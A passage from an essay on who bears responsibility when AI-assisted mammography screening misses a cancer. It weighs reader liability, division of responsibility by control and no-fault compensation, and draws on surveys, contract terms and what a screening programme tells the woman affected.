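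They set two conditions for meaningful control, called tracking and tracing. Tracking means that the whole system of people and machines responds to the relevant facts and human reasons. They give the example of software that learned to tell wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background, which worked until someone showed it a husky in the snow. The Swiss study by Blum and colleagues found a milder version of this problem. The same threshold flagged far more women on one make of X-ray machine than on another, so the flags depended partly on the machine. A reader looking at one mammogram at a time would not have noticed this.

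Tracing means that people can follow an outcome back to at least one human in the chain of design and use. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but is responsible for having chosen to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also discuss pilots, who usually have to defer to a collision-avoidance system in an emergency. Pilots should check beforehand that the cockpit will let them do what they ought to. If they checked, but an engineer or inspector failed them, responsibility moves back to that person.

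On this theory, responsibility for a missed cancer may trace back to somebody's decision to set a threshold without testing it on the local X-ray machines. The theory also supports the idea that a well-monitored programme can keep control over mammograms that nobody reads, while a hurried reader given an unexplained score might have very little control. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* makes the related point that a person's presence guarantees little when the system works at a pace and scale that people can't follow.

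The theory doesn't settle whose reasons should count. A screening programme aims to find as many cancers as it can with the readers it has, while a woman being screened wants any cancer she has to be found. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people will disagree about this, and that a system can be under meaningful human control and still serve bad goals. The review *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?* found tracing in 17 of the texts it examined and tracking in 12, but no consistent view of which conditions are essential. The theory is therefore more useful for showing investigators where to look than for deciding a case.

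### Three ways to divide it

The simplest rule is that the reader who signs the report is fully responsible for a missed cancer. The woman whose cancer was missed then knows who is responsible, and a dispute between the hospital and the software company cannot delay her claim. The reader has the image and can recommend recall whatever the AI's output is, and being responsible gives the reader a strong reason to look carefully. Pilots work under a similar rule, and Elish notes that air travel has become much safer as automation has spread, so the rule is at least compatible with safety.

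The main objection is that readers would answer for things they can't change, such as the threshold, the staffing and the software version. Suing readers won't correct a threshold that somebody else sets. Readers could protect themselves only by recalling more women.

A second proposal makes each party responsible for what it controls, which puts pressure on whoever can fix the problem. The maker is responsible for its performance claims and for warning about known weaknesses. The programme is responsible for the threshold, staffing and monitoring, and the reader for their own judgement.

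However, the woman would have to find out what went wrong before she knew whom to pursue, and each party could blame another. The maker would say that the programme chose the threshold, the programme would say that the maker never warned it about its X-ray machines, and both would say that the reader had the image. Sometimes nobody will have done anything wrong, and she will get no compensation.

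The standard the software should meet is also unclear. Lawton and colleagues ask whether to compare an AI with a reasonable AI or a reasonable clinician. A company that called the clinician's standard unfair would be admitting that its product is worse than a clinician. In screening, neither comparison works well on a single case, because people and software miss different cancers. A better test is whether the software performed as its maker claimed across thousands of women.

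A third proposal is for the programme to compensate women without proof of fault and then recover the money from anyone who was at fault. The best reason for this comes from the Spanish trial AITIC. A programme that adopted the AI strategy tested there would find more cancers overall, but would miss some that double reading finds. Because the programme would have made that choice for everyone, it is fair to expect it to look after the women whose cancers double reading would have found. Matthias observes that society already uses taxes and insurance to share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault.

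It is hard to decide which cancers should qualify for compensation. In the Norwegian data, about 18 women per 10,000 had an interval cancer within two years. At that rate, a year of English screening would be followed by about 3,900 interval cancers. If roughly six in ten were visible in hindsight, as in one small review of three-dimensional mammograms, some 2,300 women a year could claim. A scheme that paid all of them would be close to general insurance against breast cancer. To avoid this, the scheme would need a narrower test, such as the experienced-specialist standard in Sweden and Denmark.

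Compensation without proof of fault could also make everyone involved less careful if none of them bore the expense. Recovering the money from those at fault is meant to prevent this, but Lawton and colleagues warn that a claim against a software company is hard to win and that the company's contract may rule it out. They describe a proposal by Smith and Fotheringham for an insurance pool that covers harm from AI and shares the risk between clinicians and software companies. If premiums depended on each product's record, a company whose software missed more cancers than expected would pay more, and nobody would have to argue over each case.

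### One cancer, four versions

Suppose a woman's screening mammogram is reported as normal, but fourteen months later she finds a lump, and it is cancer. Her treatment would have been milder if somebody had recalled her after the screening. The cancer is visible on the old mammogram to anyone who knows where to look. When ten experienced readers review that mammogram mixed in with ordinary ones, without knowing the outcome or the AI's result, six recall her. So most readers would have found the cancer, but a careful reader could have missed it.

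| What happened | The reader answers for everything | Each party answers for what it controls | The programme pays without proof of fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI flagged the cancer and the reader dismissed it | Reader | Reader, and perhaps the programme | Programme pays, with little to recover from the maker |
| The reader and the AI both missed it | Reader | Possibly nobody | Programme pays, and recovers only if the AI did worse than claimed |
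| A low score meant only one reader looked | Reader | Programme for the threshold and display, reader for judgement | Programme pays, and recovers if the maker failed to warn it |
| The AI cleared it alone | Nobody signed | Programme, and the maker if its claims were false | Programme pays, and recovers if the maker's claims were false |

If the reader dismissed a correct flag, responsibility depends mostly on why. A reader who compared the spot with an image from three years earlier, saw no change and recorded this would have made a defensible mistake, since nearly all the women whose flags the London arbitrators overruled had no cancer. A reader who dismissed the flag without looking at the spot would be to blame. Dividing responsibility by control, rather than making the reader answer for everything, distinguishes these cases and lets investigators ask whether the programme had overwhelmed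 the reader with false flags. The maker has a good defence, because its software marked the cancer.

Suppose instead that AI had replaced the second reader, and that both the remaining reader and the AI missed the cancer. Based on the panel, a human second reader might have had about a 60% chance of noticing it. The true figure is probably lower, because people tend to overlook the same faint cancers, and arbitrators might still have cleared the woman. The programme may have been right to drop that reader if the new arrangement found as many cancers overall. Because the reader's mistake is forgivable and the software's is ordinary, this may be a real responsibility gap. Kristensen reports that Danish radiologists worry about this situation, in which one person could carry a burden that two used to share. Compensation without proof of fault works best here, because six readers out of ten would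 have recalled her.

In the version with triage, the AI gave the mammogram a low score, and the only reader saw that score before looking at the images. The reader still made the decision, but the programme had given them a reason to expect no cancer and had removed the second reader because of the same score. A fair review would show the mammogram to one panel of readers without the score and to another with it. If six out of ten readers recalled the woman without the score and only three out of ten with it, much of the fault would lie in how the programme displayed the score. Reviewers should also check whether the AI's threshold suited the X-ray machine, and whether the AI's maker knew of a problem and did not disclose it.

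If the AI cleared the mammogram alone, no reader signed anything, so the simplest rule doesn't identify anyone as responsible. The programme could have its clinical director sign for all the cleared mammograms, but in Córdoba that would have meant answering for nearly 20,000 unread examinations. Unless the director also controlled the threshold and the audits, they would be a crumple zone, taking the blame for misses they had little power to prevent. Dividing responsibility by control places it much more clearly on the programme, which decided that nobody would look. The programme may not deserve blame if it had evidence that clearance would find more cancers overall, but it would still owe the woman an explanation, and probably money.

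Holding the reader responsible for everything therefore gives the same result in three different situations and fails in the fourth. Of the other two proposals, compensation without proof of fault is the better way to get money to the woman, and dividing responsibility by control is the better way to assign blame and correct what went wrong. A programme could use both, much as the Nordic countries keep compensation separate from the discipline of doctors. Readers would still answer for their own judgement, but not for the threshold.

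### What radiologists and women say

Radiologists seem to accept responsibility when they read with AI, but not when it reads alone. Högberg, Larsson and Lång (2023), in *Anticipating artificial intelligence in mammography screening*, surveyed 47 Swedish breast radiologists in late 2021. They found that 65.9% considered the radiologist responsible to a high or somewhat high degree when AI assists, compared with 12.8% when AI reads alone. More of them held healthcare providers and developers responsible when AI reads alone. The survey is small, fewer than half of the surveyed society's members answered, and nearly half of the respondents had never used AI in breast imaging, but a fall from 31 people to six is too large to be chance.

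Of the same radiologists, 38.3% held the AI system itself responsible when it assists and 48.9% when it reads alone. Taken literally, this can only mean that the software causes the error. One respondent thought that healthcare should probably take responsibility but that the AI system and its developer "should be accountable for the result", which leaves open who would pay.

Opinion is more divided in other surveys. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of European radiologists in which 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for a bad outcome and another 41% preferred to share it with the manufacturer. *Artificial intelligence and breast cancer screening in Serbia* cites a survey of doctors and medical students in Oman, in which half wanted the doctor and the manufacturer to share legal responsibility and more than a third would leave it with the doctor. It also cites an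 Australian survey in which most radiologists were uncomfortable taking responsibility for AI triage. One of the Serbian radiologists said, "I wouldn't sign the AI results."

*Patients' Perceptions and Attitudes to the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Pesapane, Giambersio and colleagues, 2024) describes an Italian survey of women in a screening programme. About 52% thought that software developers and radiologists share responsibility for the AI's mistakes, and 94% wanted a radiologist always to give their own reading.

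Women may be less forgiving of software than of radiologists. *Women’s perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* reports that participants in Swedish interviews accepted a radiologist's miss far more readily than an AI's. They felt that people naturally make mistakes, and most expected technology in healthcare to work without errors, which no screening software can do. Two of the women gave a better reason for being stricter with software, which is that a fault can repeat itself across many more women than a radiologist's bad day would affect.

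None of these results distinguishes blame from payment. The Italian women who wanted shared responsibility may have wanted both parties to share the cost of compensation, or both to apologize. The surveys are good evidence that few people want the reader to be held responsible for an AI that worked alone, but they don't show which arrangement people would choose instead.

### Contracts and records

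Fotheringham and Smith (2024), in *Accidental injustice*, argue that healthcare providers must plan legal responsibility for AI before they adopt it. This matters in screening because a cancer may appear years later, when nobody can recreate a missing record or renegotiate a contract.

| | The reader answers for everything | Each party answers for what it controls | The programme pays without proof of fault |
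|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Insurance and training for readers, and a right to refuse unsuitable software | Accuracy claims for each make of X-ray machine, notice of updates, a named person for the threshold | The maker's agreement to repay its share, or payments into a pool |
| Stored AI outputs | What the reader saw, and when | The same, plus hidden scores, software version, threshold and X-ray machine | The same full record, for recovering money |
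| Incident review | Was the reader's decision reasonable? | What did each party contribute? | Would an experienced reader have found the cancer? Fault comes later |
| Telling the woman | The reader explains | The programme explains everyone's part | The programme explains and tells her how to claim |

Repayment is probably the hardest of these contract terms to obtain. A company that now excludes such claims will want a higher price to accept them, and a small programme has little bargaining power. National purchasing would help. Tying repayment to a measurable failure, such as a detection rate below the one the maker promised, would also help because nobody would then have to prove why the software missed a particular cancer.

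The stored record should make it possible to reconstruct what the reader knew at the time. It therefore needs to show whether each saved mark appeared before the reader decided, afterwards or not at all. The maker should also keep old versions of the software working, since a newer version might mark a cancer that the old one could not. At five kilobytes per woman, the records for a year of English screening would take up only about 11 gigabytes.

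Readers' reasons are harder to collect because writing them down takes time and, as *Radiologist burnout* warns, can cause resentment. A reader could instead click on a reason from a short list, like the categories from Aberdeen, and write a note only when none fitted.

Reviewers cannot usually say why the AI gave one mammogram a low score. Lawton and colleagues fear that clinicians will therefore be unable to learn from an AI's mistakes and will stop using it. But a programme can learn much by reviewing many cases together. If missed cancers cluster on one X-ray machine or begin after a software update, the programme can act without understanding how the software works. The review must be central because one clinic will see too few cases. The maker should supply data to the review but shouldn't run it.

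### Telling the woman

Some of the explanation should come before the screening. In the Texas survey by Ozcan and colleagues, 74.1% of women thought their consent was necessary before AI interpreted their mammogram. Asking everyone for consent would take staff time, and those who refused would still need two human readers. At a minimum, the invitation could say how many people normally look at a mammogram and what the AI decides.

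After a missed cancer, the programme should tell the woman whether reviewers could see the cancer on the old images, who or what examined them, and what will change. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a doctor who cannot explain a diagnosis to a patient because the software behind it is opaque. A screening programme likewise cannot explain why the software gave a mammogram its score, but it can explain how it used the score. It could tell her that the software rated her mammogram low-risk, that one reader examines such mammograms, that a known share of them turn out to contain cancer, and why the programme thought this acceptable. If it can't say why, it probably should not have chosen that threshold for low risk.

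How responsibility is divided affects how honest this conversation will be. A reader who bears all of it takes a personal risk by admitting that the cancer was visible. A programme that compensates women without requiring proof of fault risks less by admitting this, but it still has a budget to protect, so someone outside the programme should decide which women qualify.

Some women will not want to know that their cancer was visible 14 months earlier, and hearing it could add to their distress during treatment. The programme should therefore offer each woman the review's findings and let her choose when to hear them. If no human read her mammogram, the programme should tell her so plainly, because a letter reporting a normal result would have let her assume that someone had looked.
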